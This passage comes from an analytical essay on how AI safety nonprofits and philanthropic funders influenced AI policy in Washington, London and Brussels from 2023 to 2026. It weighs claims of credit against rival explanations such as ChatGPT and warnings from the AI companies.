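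The calculation assumes that RAND and the White House did not take the figure from the same third party, such as an AI company. If they did, the match is little evidence that RAND influenced the White House. But RAND would still have influenced the White House if an official had copied the figure from Jason Matheny's public testimony in June.

The AI safety nonprofits left their longest record of requests in Brussels, but they also had the most allies there, including rights groups and members of the European Parliament. Removing one nonprofit from that coalition would probably have changed some wording, but it is hard to tell whether it would have changed anything else.

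The Senate cases show that access can achieve little. Three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap had outside-funded AI fellows, yet it left out licences. Blumenthal chaired a subcommittee, which made him the kind of mid-level ally that Baumgartner and colleagues found most useful, but his framework never became law.

### A shortage of experts and proposals

All five decisions came when governments wanted to act but did not know how. GovAI's annual report for 2023 describes policymakers who had "quite abruptly" woken up to AI, were unsure what to do, and struggled to hire or train specialists. Concrete proposals were scarce and officials with deadlines needed them, so a small organisation with a draft could have a lot of influence. GovAI wrote memos for the British government and lent staff to its science department.

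Philanthropic money had helped to train people who could fill the gap. Matheny and Ben Buchanan both went to the White House from CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. The Washington Examiner points out that these ties do not show that donors dictated their views, because donors often support people who already agree with them, but that the support can still give those views more weight in government. Buchanan became one of the main architects of Biden's limits on chip exports to China, a role that would not have required instructions from donors.

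How much anyone can prove about the advocates' influence depends partly on how they worked. RAND advised officials while they were drafting, when rivals could not see the text or answer it. In London, people from safety groups took jobs and contracts after the prime minister had chosen a direction, so they mostly influenced how the taskforce did its work. In Brussels, nonprofits published their proposed articles, and Google and Microsoft could argue against them.

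Advocates generally did best where few people had to agree. Biden could sign an order and Sunak could redirect a taskforce without winning a vote, while an American licensing law needed majorities in both chambers. The EU is an exception, but its legislators were already committed to passing an AI law, so advocates there only had to change its contents. Advocates in Washington also had little time before the 2024 election took up much of Congress's attention.

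### Claims of credit

Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in some of 2023's most important developments. He said grantees had contributed to Biden's order, the British summit and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of American and Chinese scientists. He thought that without Open Philanthropy's earlier work, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help and "policymakers would have been slower to act". He did not say that governments would otherwise have ignored the problem or chosen different rules.

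GovAI's claims are more specific, but most are about attention to its work. In its annual report, GovAI says that negotiators on the EU's AI Act referred to its study of open-source models, and that witnesses cited the July paper on frontier regulation in testimony to the House and Senate. It also lists the economist Anton Korinek's appearance at one of Schumer's forums, where he spoke about jobs. Citations are some evidence that GovAI's arguments reached officials, but it identifies almost no decisions that would have gone differently without its work.

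Other advocates' claims varied more. Green-Lowe thought the movement had wasted the alarm of spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute shared credit for the EU deal with many other groups, and ControlAI listed Sunak's speech on extinction among its achievements.

Critics gave the advocates far more credit than most of them claimed for themselves. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described Biden's order as "heavily shaped" by RAND, and Senator Ted Cruz called RAND's role "outsized" in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Both relied on Politico, so they should count as one investigation. They gave different figures for Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND: $25 million in the Daily Beast, and $16 million for the previous year in Cruz's letter. Byline Times was more careful about Britain, warning only that the taskforce's leaders risked "being unduly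 influenced by private interests".

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate the nonprofits' influence. Dür explains that a group may overstate its influence to impress its members, and its opponents may do so to provoke a backlash. Nonprofits that depend on a few donors need to show results. Senator Cruz wrote to RAND less than eight weeks before the 2024 presidential election, in a letter that repeatedly attacked Kamala Harris, and an order written by billionaires' allies was easier to attack than one written by civil servants. A nonprofit and a senator could therefore both say that the nonprofit changed a policy, and both be wrong.

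Some people had reasons to understate the advocates' influence. Dür notes that groups may do this to avoid creating opposition. RAND earns most of its money from the federal government whichever party is in power, so it had good reason to describe its help as technical. Officials also had a reason, since they like to appear independent.

### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

The strongest rival explanation is that ChatGPT and the AI companies' own warnings would have produced much the same policies without the nonprofits' advocacy.

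Accounts from inside the White House support this. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), aides said President Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and wanted to move faster on AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and was alarmed by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. At Camp David, the two men watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House about AI's existing harms. Aides quoted by Good Morning America said Barack Obama helped too and met with industry leaders.

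The presidential aides' account explains the order's urgency and its attention to labelling synthetic media better than RAND's involvement does, although aides have an interest in making the president look like the driving force. Their account does not explain why the order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Some of the best evidence for the rival explanation in Britain comes from a history published by GovAI, an AI safety nonprofit. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write that ChatGPT galvanised concern that Britain's light-touch approach might not be enough. They also show that some of the ideas predated ChatGPT. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, and the government's 2021 AI strategy included plans for work on more severe risks.

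The British timetable also shows that ChatGPT's release was not enough by itself to make ministers focus on safety. Five months later, they still wanted the taskforce mainly to spread the use of AI. They turned to safety only around the time Sunak met the company heads and the extinction statement came out.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting, Sunak surprised the executives by turning from economic opportunities to the risks, and asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If accurate, this is the best insider testimony that a nonprofit's campaign reached the prime minister. However, the meeting took place on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. Sunak may have heard about it while the organisers were collecting signatures, or the sources may have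 merged two memories. Dür warns that people recalling a decision often make the events sound neater than they were.

Unlike any nonprofit, the companies could have stopped the testing programme by refusing to take part. TIME also reports that officials asked for the models' weights while negotiating the testing agreement. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request because it depended on their cooperation.

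However, the companies' warnings were partly connected to the safety movement. Ritchie and colleagues describe OpenAI's founding in 2015 as part of a wider conversation about the dangers of advanced AI, which included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two of the movement's main donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The executives made their most famous warning by signing a statement that a nonprofit had written.

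How much the advocacy explains depends on how far back the counterfactual goes. If only the 2023 advocacy had been missing, governments would very probably still have acted. The EU would have passed its law, probably with some duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and Biden would have signed an order. The companies would still have warned about their products. The details would have differed. The reporting threshold might have been different, and the British taskforce might have taken longer to find people who could test a model. Without the movement's previous ten years of research, career advice and argument, the focus on catastrophic risk would have been much less certain, because some of the company heads who raised it might have thought differently or never started their companies.

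The Trump administration had little sympathy for the safety groups, yet it embraced government testing in spring 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a partial test of how much the 2023 advocacy mattered. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, as saying that future models with such risks should be released only after being "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Supporters of licensing had asked for something close to this in 2023.

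This suggests that an alarming enough model can change a government's position when advocates have not. The change also fits Berger's claim about timing, because it came two and a half years after Biden's order. By then the American testing institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, so officials did not have to build an institute during a scare.

### What survived

The decision with the best evidence of nonprofit influence was also one of the easiest to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had turned the order's reporting requirement into a permanent regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) noted soon afterwards that the proposed regulation might be stalled for good. The reporting threshold survived elsewhere, including in California's law on frontier models.

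Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy has an enormous advantage in Washington, which is one reason most campaigns fail. An executive order avoids that obstacle because the president can issue it without Congress, but the next president can cancel it the same way. In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models are now law, so their opponents are the ones who have to change existing policy. Those duties kept their start date when legislators postponed other parts of the AI Act.

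Britain kept its AI Security Institute but dropped part of the institute's original purpose. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with a significant part in building international cooperation and describes a sharp turn in its policy. AI companies' duties in Britain remain voluntary.

Pre-release access is voluntary in Washington too. Despite Hassett's comparison with drug approval, Trump's June 2026 order only invites companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. Biden's order made reporting compulsory but did not give officials the models themselves.

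Funding, the only kind of request the Senate roadmap granted in full, has lasted better. Goldman reports that in January 2026 Congress approved $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million to expand the testing institute, although a conservative think tank still considered the institute underfunded.

Appointments have been less secure. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In spring 2026 the administration dismissed a later director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he started. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about his appointment.
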